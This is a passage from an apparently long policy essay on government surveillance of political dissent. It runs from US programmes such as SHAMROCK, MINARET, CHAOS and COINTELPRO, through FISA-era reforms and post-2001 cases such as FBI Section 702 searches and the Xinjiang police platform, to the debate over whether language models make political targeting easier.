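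The point about phones is a good one for most people, who have never written to a foreign target. It is weaker for an exile or a foreign correspondent, whose emails abroad may cover much of their life. Language models weaken it further because they can infer someone's politics from messages about other subjects, so a small part of a person's correspondence can reveal more than it did when the Second Circuit ruled in 2019.

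Even if the Second Circuit's view prevailed, it would not affect most machine reading. Its rule applies when an agency makes a query, so a judge might have to approve a search for Anna's emails, but not the overnight run that ranked her 212th. The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Chatrie* does not settle the question either, because it concerned records that police demanded from Google, not messages that only the government's own software had read.

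## Surveillance of dissent in the United States, 1945 to 1978

The surveillance rules that American courts now argue over exist largely because of what intelligence agencies did in the three decades after the Second World War. Most of what the public knows about those activities comes from the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) and its companion volumes. The committee, led by Senator Frank Church, spent 15 months examining agency files and questioning officials. It found that agencies had often spied on Americans for their political beliefs, even when they posed no threat of violence and were not working for a hostile foreign power.

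Five programmes matter most here. The NSA read people's communications under SHAMROCK and MINARET. The Army's programme and the FBI's COINTELPRO relied mainly on agents, informants and police reports, and the CIA's CHAOS used both kinds of source. Informants were much more common than electronic surveillance. The committee found them in 83 percent of a random sample of domestic intelligence cases, and found electronic surveillance in 5 percent.

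### SHAMROCK

During World War II, censorship laws gave military intelligence access to international telegrams. In August 1945 two Army representatives went to New York to ask the telegraph companies to keep supplying foreign governments' messages. According to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, Western Union agreed, but an ITT official refused. The representatives returned to ITT and suggested to a vice president that the company would not want to be the only one not cooperating. ITT gave in, and RCA also agreed to cooperate.

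The companies' lawyers had all advised against taking part. The executives wanted a promise that the Attorney General would protect them, and in 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. The following year his office asked Congress to legalise the arrangement, but chose not to press for a vote because it would have required debate on the Senate floor.

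The Army wanted foreign telegrams, especially those in code, but RCA and ITT eventually handed over nearly all their international traffic, including Americans' private messages. For years, staff sorted paper tapes and microfilm by hand. A former NSA official remembered "literally miles and miles and miles of punched tape", and several witnesses thought the volume would have made it impossible to select messages by their content.

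RCA began storing telegrams on magnetic tape, and by 1964 NSA computers could check the tapes against a list of words and names. This let the agency pull out the telegrams of any American on the list. In the programme's last two or three years, analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

The companies never asked what NSA did with the telegrams, and NSA never told them it was reading Americans' messages. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK in May 1975, after the Senate inquiry had begun. NSA said the telegrams were no longer a valuable source and the risk of exposure had grown.

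### MINARET

NSA's list of names began in the early 1960s, when the FBI supplied the names of Americans who had dealings with Cuba and the Secret Service wanted warning of threats to the president. In October 1967 the Army's intelligence chief, General William Yarborough, asked NSA for any sign that foreign governments were controlling or influencing American "peace" groups and "Black Power" organisations. A senior NSA official called the request unprecedented.

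Over the next six years, agencies put about 1,200 Americans on the civil disturbance watch list. The FBI supplied roughly 950 of the names, which included celebrities and ordinary protesters as well as members of radical groups. NSA gave the work the codename MINARET in July 1969. Its new charter covered people whose activities "may result in civil disturbances", whether or not they had a foreign connection. Each intercepted message still had to have at least one end abroad.

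Putting one person on the NSA's watch list could lead the agency to collect messages from anyone who wrote to or mentioned that person. The NSA picked up messages about a peace concert, a correspondent's report from Southeast Asia to a magazine in New York, and even a message from a supporter of the Vietnam War inviting speakers to a rally. It sent other agencies about 2,000 reports between 1969 and 1973. The FBI used them for leads, and the CIA added them to its files on alleged radicals.

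The Church Committee found no evidence in this material that American dissidents had significant foreign support or were under significant foreign control. Raymond Wannall, a senior FBI intelligence official, testified that the names the FBI supplied had produced very little of use. General Lew Allen, who became NSA's director in 1973, said that NSA's work had helped prevent a major terrorist act. Both could be right, because NSA was also looking for terrorists, and a success against them would not be evidence that watching peace groups was useful.

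A separate watch list for drug traffickers helped end MINARET. Federal narcotics agents had concluded that they could not legally tap public phones in New York, so they asked NSA to monitor the international lines that carried the calls. NSA began to worry that it was doing police work. In 1973, prosecutors dropped a criminal case rather than reveal that NSA had intercepted some of the defendants' messages. Allen stopped distributing the reports that summer. In October, Attorney General Elliot Richardson told him that the watch lists were legally questionable, and NSA stopped accepting Americans' names.

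### The Army's files

The Army's domestic programme, CONUS Intel ("continental United States intelligence"), began in 1965 in response to urban riots. The government sometimes sent troops into cities to restore order, so commanders had reason to want advance warning. But the Army collected anything that "related even remotely" to active people or groups in places with "the potential" for disorder, which could describe almost any city.

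By 1970 more than 1,000 investigators were building files on nearly every activist group in the country, from the Ku Klux Klan to Women's Strike for Peace, according to Today in Civil Liberties History. The Church Committee estimated that the files covered 100,000 Americans and a similar number of organisations. Agents went to a Halloween party for schoolchildren in Washington because they suspected a local dissident might be there. They infiltrated a coalition of church youth groups in Colorado and attended a priests' conference on birth control. Investigators also opened files on Senator Adlai Stevenson and Congressman Abner Mikva for taking part in peaceful meetings.

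The Harvard Crimson, citing the New York Times, reported that the Army got most of its information from local police and the FBI. The Army stored it in computers, and congressional staff studied the printouts for the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Army Surveillance of Civilians*. They found that most entries concerned peaceful activity and were of no practical value to commanders. Knowing who attended a conference on birth control, for example, would not help an officer decide where to send troops in a riot.

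Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, exposed the programme in a magazine article in January 1970. Other former agents also came forward, including John M. O'Brien, whose statement a senator placed in the Congressional Record. The Defense Department restricted the collection in 1971. The Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over the programme in 1972, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Laird v. Tatum*.

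### CHAOS

President Lyndon Johnson wanted to know whether foreigners were behind the protests and riots. In August 1967 the CIA's director, Richard Helms, had his counterintelligence staff set up a group to find out. The fullest account of the group is *Special Operations Group*, a chapter in the 1975 report of the Rockefeller Commission, a presidential commission on the CIA's activities inside the United States.

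The group, later called Operation CHAOS, drew mainly on FBI reports. It also gave a list of names to a CIA project in New York that secretly opened letters, and received enough mail in return to fill two filing-cabinet drawers. Another agency, evidently the NSA, supplied about 1,100 more pages from its interception programme. From late 1969 CHAOS also recruited its own agents, fewer than 30 in all. Most worked abroad, but the CIA used three to gather information on Americans at home. It told one to "get as close as possible" to the organisers of the 1971 May Day protests in Washington.

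In six years the CIA's Operation CHAOS indexed some 300,000 names and opened personal files on 7,200 Americans. It sent more than 3,000 memoranda to the FBI and 37 highly sensitive ones to the White House and other senior officials. One file shows how easily the collection strayed from its purpose. The CIA opened it on Grove Press because the company had published a book by Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union. Analysts then clipped reviews of *I Am Curious (Yellow)*, a sexually explicit film that Grove Press distributed.

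CHAOS slowed down in 1972 as the protests did. In August 1973 William Colby, the CIA's new director, restricted it to collecting information abroad.

### COINTELPRO and the King recording

Unlike the other programs, the FBI's COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", was meant to harm its targets. The Bureau began it in 1956 against the Communist Party and extended it to targets including the Klan, black activists and the student left. Senior officials believed the law did not let them control some of these groups, so they set out to "disrupt" the groups and "neutralize" individuals.

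Some of the tactics were petty. FBI agents filled in forms offering housing to visiting demonstrators, who then made long, useless journeys to the addresses given. Other tactics could have got people killed. The FBI sent a Chicago gang leader an anonymous letter claiming the Black Panthers planned to kill him, hoping he would retaliate. Agents also wrote to an activist's husband accusing her of infidelity, and the local office later reported that its letter had "contributed very strongly" to the end of the marriage.

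The FBI was investigating alleged Communist influence on Martin Luther King, and Attorney General Robert Kennedy received information from a wiretap. The Bureau also hid microphones in King's hotel rooms and mailed him a tape made from the recordings. One agent testified that this was an attempt to destroy King's marriage. King and his advisers understood the accompanying note as a threat to release the tape unless he killed himself. The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* date the mailing to 21 November 1964, ten days before King met the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover.

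The Bureau's own documents show why it targeted King. After his "I Have a Dream" speech, its domestic intelligence division called him the "most dangerous and effective Negro leader in the country". By 1968 headquarters was arguing that he might one day abandon non-violence. The Bureau kept trying to damage his reputation after his death that year.

The FBI ended COINTELPRO in April 1971, the month after burglars took files from its office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent copies to newspapers and members of Congress.

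### Looking for a foreign hand

Officials began CHAOS, MINARET and many FBI investigations to find out whether a foreign power was influencing Americans. To do so, they had to learn a great deal about Americans who had done nothing wrong. The Rockefeller Commission thought this made trouble almost inevitable at the CIA, because nobody could identify a protester's foreign contacts without first studying the protester.

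The Rockefeller Commission concluded that the CIA's repeated negative findings about foreign involvement in American dissent had themselves led to further White House demands. In November 1967 the CIA told Johnson that it had no evidence of significant foreign money behind the peace movement. In 1968 it reported that student radicalism grew out of discontent at home. In June 1969 Tom Charles Huston, an aide to President Richard Nixon, suggested that the agency was not looking hard enough and asked what gaps it needed to fill. The CIA again found very little evidence of Communist funding and none of Communist control, and a few months later CHAOS began recruiting its own agents. Two more studies, in 1970 and 1971, also found no foreign control.

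The FBI investigated the NAACP, the country's best-known civil rights organisation, for more than 25 years to see whether it had Communist connections. A report from the first year had already found that the NAACP tended to "steer clear" of them. When a field office concluded that one of Martin Luther King's advisers was not a Communist sympathiser, headquarters told it to keep investigating him until there was also "substantial evidence that he is anti-Communist".

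This pattern does not explain all of the surveillance. SHAMROCK spread to Americans on the watch list because the companies changed how they stored telegrams. The Army's programme began in response to riots, and much of COINTELPRO came from hostility to its targets. The agencies had some reason to look, since the FBI did catch foreign agents working secretly in the country in these years, but nobody had decided in advance what result would be enough to stop.

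Secrecy made it harder for anyone else to stop these programs. NSA kept its name off MINARET reports and left them out of its ordinary files. CHAOS staff worked in a vaulted basement, and in 1972 the CIA would not let its own Inspector General's staff see the operation's files. Helms had told the head of CHAOS to keep part of the work from his immediate superior. Officials at both agencies said the restrictions protected the privacy of the Americans concerned. This was probably true to some extent, but the restrictions also kept the files from people whose job was to ask whether they should exist.

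Many insiders knew about the surveillance. The CIA formally briefed more than 600 of its staff on CHAOS, and in 1971 a group of 14 middle managers questioned whether it was proper. A memorandum the following year recorded Helms's view that CHAOS was legitimate work and should not be ended just because some staff disliked it. At least two attorneys general and two defence secretaries knew in general terms that NSA was monitoring Americans' international messages, and none stopped it. Objections had more effect once they came from a former officer writing in a magazine, or from a court.

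### What people had time to read

All these programmes depended on people reading or listening. On the lines NSA monitored for drug traffickers, an East Coast intercept station sent fewer than one call in ten to headquarters, which passed on fewer than one in ten of those. Operators had to review many innocent personal and business conversations to find the fewer than 1 percent of calls that were passed on.

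CHAOS eventually had a staff of 52, and by 1969 its main problem was a backlog of unread reports. Analysts had little time to judge what mattered, so they indexed every name they came across. This helps explain why the index held about 40 names for every American with a personal file. Most of the 300,000 people and organisations in the index got no close attention, but a search could still bring up every document that mentioned them.

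The shortage of people to read private communications protected ordinary dissenters much more than it protected leaders. Martin Luther King Jr. was already famous, so the FBI could find him without reading every American's mail. Once it had chosen him, it had the resources to follow his movements, tap phones and bug hotel rooms for years.

### Keith, FISA and the new committees

The first major remedy came from the Supreme Court in June 1972. The government had tapped the phones of three Americans without a warrant and then charged them with conspiring to destroy government property. It argued that the president could order such taps to protect national security. In *United States v. United States District Court*, usually called the Keith case after the trial judge, the Court held that the government needs a warrant for electronic surveillance of domestic organisations, even to protect national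 security. It did not decide what rules apply to foreign powers and their agents.

The decision did not mention NSA, but it was Richardson's main reason for doubting the watch lists. The FBI's director, Clarence Kelley, argued that it did not apply because NSA had not targeted anyone in the way a wiretap does, and so had not carried out "electronic surveillance" in the relevant sense. The Church Committee found this argument hard to defend, since the FBI had given NSA hundreds of names.

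MINARET had ended only by administrative decision. The committee warned that NSA could resume the watch lists whenever the executive branch ordered it to, because no statute expressly forbade them. FISA, passed in 1978, dealt with much of this problem and with the question the Court had left open by requiring the government to get a judge's order before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence.

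Congress also created permanent committees to watch the agencies, in the Senate in 1976 and in the House in 1977. Before then, it had seldom asked how the agencies spent their money. The Senate's resolution, reprinted in the *United States Senate Manual, 107th Congress*, requires its committee to "oversee and make continuing studies" of intelligence work.

Limits on the military were weaker. Congress considered several bills to curb the armed forces' collection of information about civilians but passed none, according to The American Scholar's *Spies Among Us*. Baskir's *Reflections on the Senate Investigation of Army Surveillance* quotes one objection, that a bill lumped together "all kinds of innocent information or literature". The main restrictions were therefore the Defense Department's own, beginning with its 1971 directive, and its current rules are also largely internal.

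### Whether the period is still a guide

Defenders of the agencies argue that these reforms make the period a poor guide to the present. In the early 1970s no statute governed NSA's interception work, and no judge or congressional committee regularly checked it. The agency's general counsel believed that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when it intercepted Americans' international messages for foreign intelligence. An NSA director who put 1,200 protesters on a watch list today would be breaking the law, and would have to hide the list from a court, two committees and the agency's own lawyers.

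FISA's probable-cause test also addresses the reasoning behind CHAOS and MINARET. Those programmes collected people's messages to find out whether they had foreign ties, whereas the test requires evidence that someone is working for a foreign power before collection begins. This is an improvement, and probably the defenders' best point.

The law did not restrain officials who were willing to ignore it. In 1970 the heads of the CIA and the FBI told Nixon in a signed document that opening mail was illegal and had stopped. It was illegal, but the CIA was still doing it and continued until 1973. The man who had run the FBI's intelligence division for ten years testified that he had never heard anyone there, himself included, ask whether a plan was lawful. New statutes would have made little difference to him unless somebody outside the Bureau could see what it was doing.

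The probable-cause test also applies to only some of what agencies collect today. It did not protect the email of Anna, the invented student, because NSA was targeting the foreign official she wrote to. In 1976, the Church Committee noted that NSA still picked up Americans' international messages while looking for foreign intelligence, and it asked Congress to decide who could receive those messages and for what use.

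## Surveillance of dissent since 2001

American law restricted domestic spying much more tightly in 2001 than in 1965, and the surveillance of dissent revealed since 2001 has been less severe. Military staff have filed reports on peace meetings, and FBI staff have searched for protesters' messages without good reason. But no public record shows either trying to wreck people's lives, as the FBI did under COINTELPRO.

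After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised a set of programmes called Stellar Wind. One of them collected communications between Americans and suspected foreign terrorists without the court orders that FISA required. Goitein (2026), in *Review and Reform*, calls this a clear violation of the act. Stellar Wind was aimed at terrorists, not political opponents. The dispute over it led Congress to create Section 702.

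The documented cases of surveillance of dissent differ in what officials looked at and in whether anyone ruled against them.

| Case | Private communications | AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon reports on antiwar meetings, 2003–2007 | A few forwarded emails | No | Collection lawful, but reports kept too long |
| FBI searches for protesters, donors and others | Yes | None reported | Against the rules; FISA Court found the FBI's practice unlawful in 2018 |
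| GCHQ and Amnesty International, 2015 ruling | Yes | None reported | Interception lawful, but emails kept unlawfully |
| Unit 8200 and Palestinian civilians, 2014 letter | Yes | None reported | No public ruling; the army disputed the account |
| Xinjiang police platform | Phone use and phone searches | Mostly simple automatic rules | Permitted by the authorities |
| US review of student visa holders, from 2025 | No, public posts | Yes, according to press reports | Judge ruled the related deportation policy unconstitutional |

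### The Pentagon's TALON reports

In 2003 the Defense Department set up TALON (Threat and Local Observation Notice) to collect reports of suspicious activity near its bases and staff. In December 2005 NBC News obtained a list of about 1,500 incidents from the database. Nearly four dozen were antiwar meetings or protests. One was a gathering at a Quaker meeting house in Lake Worth, Florida, where people planned a protest against military recruiting in high schools. The American Civil Liberties Union later counted at least 186 protests in the files it obtained.

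Some of the information came from a federal agent, who had passed on emails that protest organisers sent to their mailing lists. The released files contain no evidence that the military intercepted the emails, and the system did not use AI.

The Pentagon had a reasonable purpose, since bases and recruiting offices are obvious targets. Officials described the reports as tips that nobody had yet checked. But the Pentagon defined the category so broadly that it repeated the mistake of the Army's 1960s programme.

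The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in 2007 that the military had collected the reports lawfully, to protect its people and property. But the office that ran the database had broken a rule requiring it to review reports on Americans within 90 days and delete those it did not need. The Pentagon closed the database that September. The rule against keeping such files dated from the reforms of the 1970s and had little effect until a journalist published the list.

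### The FBI's searches for protesters, donors and politicians

The FBI's Section 702 searches were more intrusive because they could return the text of people's messages. Every search was supposed to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, but FBI staff broke this rule many times. According to Goitein, the government told the FISA Court in March 2022 about more than 278,000 improper searches of raw FISA data.

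In June 2020 an FBI employee searched Section 702 data for 133 people who had been arrested at protests over the previous three weeks, the news site The Record reported when the court's opinion came out. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) later put the number at 141 and linked the searches to protests over the police killing of George Floyd. The FBI had no information connecting these people to anything the data was likely to contain.

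After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, agents ran thousands of searches about it, looking for foreign ties they had no particular reason to expect. Improper searches related to civil unrest numbered in the tens of thousands between November 2020 and December 2021. One analyst searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, saying the campaign was a target of foreign influence. According to the FISA Court's April 2022 opinion, Justice Department lawyers found that only eight of the search terms were connected closely enough to foreign influence to justify a search.

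Goitein also lists improper searches for members of Congress, a local political party, journalists and political commentators. One search was for a state judge who had contacted the FBI to report civil rights violations by a local police chief. In another, FBI staff searched for two men whom a witness had described as "Middle Eastern" and had seen loading boxes labelled Drano, a drain cleaner, into a vehicle.

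Many of the other searches had no obvious political angle. FBI staff looked up people who had come to an FBI office to make repairs, victims who had reported crimes, candidates for police jobs and competitors in an athletic event. They also searched for people on both sides of American politics. This suggests that many employees had got used to searching for any name that came up, rather than choosing people for their opinions. In 2018 the FISA Court had already complained of searches showing "a misunderstanding of the querying standard — or indifference to it".

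FBI staff often used one system to search several databases at once, and until the summer of 2021 it included data collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act unless they opted out. According to staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, searches for US persons fell from about 3.2 million in the first half of that year to 223,041 in the second, after the FBI reversed the default. Almost all of the searches in the first half came from one user looking in bulk for possible victims of a Russian hacking campaign, so the new default was not the only cause of the fall.

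From 2018 to 2024, the FBI needed a court order in a small group of ordinary criminal investigations before it could read the results of its searches for Americans. Goitein counts at least 100 occasions when this rule applied, and the FBI did not get an order on any of them. The FISA Court ruled in 2018 that the FBI's procedures, as applied, were inconsistent with both FISA and the Fourth Amendment. It later accepted revised procedures, and in April 2022 it approved them again despite the violations it had just described.

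### What officials and their defenders answer

The government first answers that the worst incidents are old. According to ODNI's *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection* (2023), all the FBI violations in the April 2022 opinion predated a series of remedies the Bureau introduced between summer 2021 and the end of 2022. A senior FBI official told The Record that the searches for arrested protesters came from "a lack of understanding" by the person who ran them, who then received more training.

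Adam Klein, a law and security scholar and former PCLOB chair, defended Section 702 before the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2026. In *Review and Reform*, Klein (2026) wrote that in nearly two decades there had "not been one documented case of intentional abuse" of Section 702. He acknowledged improper searches but called them unintentional. He argued that an American's routine messages are unlikely to be in the database because the law bars targeting Americans, and that the FBI sees only a small part of the database.

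Klein also thinks that too few searches can be dangerous. The government had collected Major Nidal Hasan's emails to Anwar al-Awlaki, a terrorist cleric, before Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood, an Army base in Texas, in 2009. One email discussed whether a suicide bomber may kill innocent people. An official inquiry found that investigators should have searched the database to see whether al-Awlaki had replied. More recently, the FBI revealed that a search for an American had uncovered a link to a foreign terrorist group. The suspect had picked targets in the United States and obtained the means to attack them. The FBI stopped the plot within weeks.

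The remedies seem to have largely worked. In the first year after Congress tightened the rules in April 2024, 98.66 percent of the FBI's recorded searches for US persons complied with them, according to PCLOB's staff, and about one in 75 did not. The staff also worried that FBI employees now avoid justified searches because of the paperwork and because they fear being punished for a mistake. Nextgov called this a notable emphasis for a watchdog that has usually concentrated on misuse.

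### Whether anyone abused Section 702 on purpose

Klein's claim holds up for collection. He also states it more narrowly, writing that no one has documented the government intentionally targeting an American under Section 702, and nothing in the released opinions contradicts that. The NSA may have made mistakes about a target's location or nationality, but these are rare.

The claim is wrong about searches, some of which were intentional abuses. The Brennan Center for Justice cites an NSA analyst who searched for the communications of two people the analyst had met through an online dating service. Others at the NSA looked up a prospective tenant for a property they owned. Nobody could have believed these searches would produce foreign intelligence. The abuses involved very few people and were committed for private rather than political reasons.

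An FBI employee deliberately looked up the people arrested in June 2020, but the public record does not show whether that employee knew the search was improper or wanted to use the results against the protesters. Confusion could plausibly explain one employee's search, but it is a less convincing explanation for tens of thousands of searches in about a year. The evidence suggests that many FBI staff did not much care whether they had a proper reason to search. Their indifference falls short of a political campaign, but it could still harm the people they looked up.

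Documented cases may understate the total, because the government did not keep complete records. In 2018 Justice Department reviewers were checking only a small share of the FBI's searches, and the FISA Court thought many violations had probably gone unnoticed. The FBI's filter for a target's contacts did not record each use, and the Justice Department's inspector general acknowledged in 2025 that the unrecorded searches may have included sensitive ones. He found that the earlier widespread violations seemed to have stopped, but could not conclude that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past".

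Goitein points out that some violations, including improper searches for a US senator and a state senator, came after the FBI had introduced many of its remedies. Violations were much less common by then. The 2020 and 2021 searches resembled CHAOS in one respect, since officials searched Americans' messages for a foreign connection before they had any evidence of one.

### Amnesty's emails and the Unit 8200 letter

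People who suspect they are under surveillance in Britain can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court that can examine secret files. After Edward Snowden's leaks, Amnesty International and other human rights groups asked it whether GCHQ had intercepted their communications. In June 2015 the tribunal found that GCHQ had intercepted and read one group's emails, then kept them for longer than its own rules allowed. The tribunal mistakenly identified the group as an Egyptian organisation, but wrote to the groups nine days later to say that the emails were Amnesty's.

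The tribunal held that intercepting the emails was lawful and proportionate, but that keeping them was unlawful. It found that nobody had looked at them after the time limit and awarded no compensation. The government welcomed the finding that the interception was lawful, and said the breach of policy was not serious enough to justify damages.

The ruling did not explain why GCHQ wanted a human rights organisation's emails. Amnesty's staff may have been writing to someone the agency had a good reason to watch, or Amnesty itself may have been the target. Whether this was surveillance of dissent depends largely on the reason, which is still secret. In a related case, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that Britain's bulk interception system at the time had lacked adequate safeguards for privacy and for journalists' sources.

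Israel's best-known case became public in September 2014, when 43 reservists from Unit 8200 signed a letter refusing to take part in further operations against Palestinians. They wrote that the unit collected information on people whether or not they were involved in violence, and that Israel used it for "political persecution" and to recruit informers. They also said that the strict limits on spying on Israeli citizens did not protect Palestinians.

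The army replied that it had no record of the specific violations the letter described and that the signatories had not first raised them with their commanders. More than 200 other members of the unit signed a letter rejecting the criticism. A few months later, the army dismissed the 43 signatories from reserve duty. No court or public inquiry settled which account was right. The signatories risked their positions by speaking out, which is another reason to take their account seriously.

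### The Xinjiang platform

Software helped police in Xinjiang, a region of western China, decide whom to detain. The authorities have closely monitored Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples there since about 2016. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform gathers data from checkpoints, cameras, phone searches and home visits, and sends officers the names of people to investigate.

For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the app that officers used with the platform. Officers had to enter details such as a person's height, blood type and car. The app told them to investigate people who used an unusual amount of electricity, avoided their neighbours or stopped using a smartphone. It also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and virtual private networks, which hide what someone does online. People could therefore come under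 suspicion for how they communicated, even if the police had not read their messages.

According to a Chinese government bulletin leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the detention camps, and put 706 in criminal detention.

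This is the clearest documented case of officials locking up large numbers of people chosen by software. The software was not very advanced. Human Rights Watch found that it relied partly on simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drove a car registered to somebody else. Such rules are bound to flag many harmless people, but the authorities had little reason to worry about that because they could detain people without charge or trial.

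China's government said the measures were a lawful response to terrorism and separatism, after attacks that included one that killed 31 people at a railway station in 2014. It described the camps as vocational training centres and the leaked documents as fabrications. Human Rights Watch thinks many of the surveillance practices violate even Chinese law. The officials who ran them had the government's approval, and no Chinese court is known to have ruled against the practices.

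### Student visas

The best-known American use of AI against political expression involves public posts, not private communications. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department had begun using AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. The programme, called "Catch and Revoke", looked for people who seemed to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. From June 2025 the department also told new student visa applicants to make their accounts public, so posts meant for friends became open to review.

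Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the policy by arguing that a visa is a privilege and that the United States need not host people who support terrorists. In practice, the policy reached beyond cases few would dispute, such as refusing entry to somebody who raises money for Hamas. The government revoked the visa of Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, and detained her for six weeks. The main public evidence against her was an article she had co-written with three others in the student newspaper, criticising the university's response to the war in Gaza.

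In a lawsuit brought by university teachers' associations, William Young, a federal judge in Boston, ruled in September 2025 that senior officials had violated the First Amendment by deliberately using deportation to frighten non-citizens out of pro-Palestinian speech. The government had argued that no such policy existed and that officials had judged each case separately under existing law.

A Homeland Security official testified at trial that analysts had looked into more than 5,000 people, most of them listed on Canary Mission, a website that profiles people it accuses of hating Israel. Private activists had therefore done much of the searching by hand, and the trial evidence does not show that AI picked out the best-known students. AI review of visa holders' posts is well reported, but nobody has publicly traced a particular deportation case to a model's output.

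### NSPM-7 and the terrorism designations

The fears about citizens' private communications centre on NSPM-7, a memorandum on domestic terrorism that President Trump signed on 25 September 2025, two weeks after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. It directs the FBI's terrorism task forces to investigate and disrupt networks behind political violence, including their organisers and funders. It lists "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" among the common themes of such violence.

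The White House presents the memorandum as a response to real attacks, and the memorandum refers throughout to violence and crime. The FBI should investigate political murders, but millions of peaceful people dislike capitalism, so the listed themes are a very poor guide to who is dangerous. An investigator who started from those themes would examine people's opinions first and then look for a crime.

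NSPM-7 creates no new power to intercept communications, but a terrorism designation could make existing powers easier to use. In November 2025 the State Department designated four far-left groups in Germany, Italy and Greece as terrorist organisations. The NSA could then more easily justify targeting a member in Berlin under Section 702's terrorism certification. If an American campaigner had written to that member, the FBI might later argue that a search for the campaigner was likely to find foreign intelligence.

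The designation also affects what the campaigner may lawfully do. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated foreign groups training or expert advice, even for peaceful activity. Someone who helped the German group draft a petition could therefore become a criminal suspect. FISA offers some protection if the government wants to target the campaigner directly, because a judge may not treat an American as a foreign agent solely because of speech or association protected by the First Amendment.

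No public document shows that an agency has used the designations to read American campaigners' messages. A recent rise in the FBI's "sensitive" searches, those for political, media or religious organisations or people prominent in them, could be a warning sign. The FBI ran 839 in 2025, up from 227 the year before, according to PCLOB's staff. The FBI said it had not formally studied the increase but attributed it to "significant operational need" and to staff becoming more familiar with the rules. NSPM-7 appeared too late in the year to explain much of the rise, and some of the searches may have been meant to warn politicians or journalists about foreign hackers. The published number does not separate those from searches for critics.

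The FISA Court may know more, but the government has still not released the court's March 2026 opinion. On 24 November 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for a copy.

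## The argument that AI makes political targeting easier

Even without a documented American or British case, critics argue that language models have made it much easier to find a government's opponents in private messages, and that people are losing the protection they had when it was hard. Just Security's articles on the military's use of AI contain most of this argument, which has five premises:

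1. Agencies never had enough linguists and analysts to read most of what they collected, and this limited how many people they could watch.
2. Language models largely remove that limit.
3. Agencies already hold a great deal of data on their own citizens, and they can buy more.
4. Governments have used such data against critics before.
5. Present rules mostly govern what agencies collect and which searches they run, and put few limits on what software may work out from the data.

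Critics conclude that a government could now find its opponents faster and with fewer staff, and would need little new legal authority to do it.

### Whether scarce analysts protected anyone

Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), imagines an NSA linguist who understands all 22 dialects of Arabic. Such linguists would be so rare that the NSA would save them for its most important targets. Software that handles every dialect at once removes the need to choose between targets. Such scarcity protected ordinary dissenters in the CHAOS years, though not people as prominent as Martin Luther King.

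But human review also intruded on innocent people's privacy. Operators looking for drug traffickers in the 1970s heard many personal conversations that software could have discarded, and the FISA Court has suggested that automated processing may protect privacy. Such filtering would help a couple discussing their divorce, but not a critic of the government if an official has asked the software to find critics, because it will pass her messages to an analyst.

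Reading everything by machine would cost thousands of dollars a day, while human listeners would cost millions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using a system called Maven and twenty people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000 support staff. Judging what a caller meant is harder than spotting a tank in an image, and somebody should still check what the software flags, so staffing still limits surveillance to some extent, although an agency can decide to check less.

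Software can also keep records that people would not. An official who asks a model for a list of people opposed to arms sales leaves a typed request, which an inspector could read years later. The NSA kept MINARET reports out of its ordinary files. AI could therefore make political spying easier to prove if the system keeps full logs and someone independent can read them. The FBI's contact filter did not keep full logs. Government contracts often require "zero data retention", according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. The company that supplies the model then keeps no copy of officials' requests, so the agency holds the only logs.

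### Data, intentions and the law

Rostoum doubts that data already held by agencies is as exposed as critics fear. She writes that agencies sometimes collect Americans' communications incidentally but do not analyse them, and that the system restricts analysis. Analysis is restricted, but agencies do search the Section 702 store for information about Americans. Just Security warns that AI could help the NSA choose many more foreign targets, and the store would then grow to include messages from any American who writes to them. Analysts now review every proposed target, so their time also limits the number of targets.

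Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* that it "seems unlikely" the Pentagon wants Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in US law. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called the idea "crazy". They may well be right about the Pentagon's present aims, but those aims can change. The CIA set up CHAOS because a president wanted to know who was behind the protests.

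In 2025, President Trump sent more than 8,000 National Guard troops and Marines to six American cities to police protests, which Just Security presents as a warning. The deployments show a willingness to use the military at home, but they are not evidence of a plan to read anyone's messages. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told The Hill that people should look at what the government can do now, because "use cases tend to come later". That reasoning alone would justify fear of almost any new tool, but it is more persuasive here because governments have repeatedly used surveillance against their critics.

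Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answers that mass domestic surveillance is already illegal, The Washington Times (2026) reports. Much of what critics fear would be illegal. Officials who compiled a list of protesters in order to punish them would violate the First Amendment, and analysts may not search Section 702 data for that purpose. But the law puts much weaker limits on the steps that could lead to such a list. An agency can buy location records without conducting what officials call surveillance, and a model can label stored messages without making what the NSA calls a query. According to Just Security, Congress has not addressed the use of AI in Section 702 surveillance at all.

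### Who would be left to refuse

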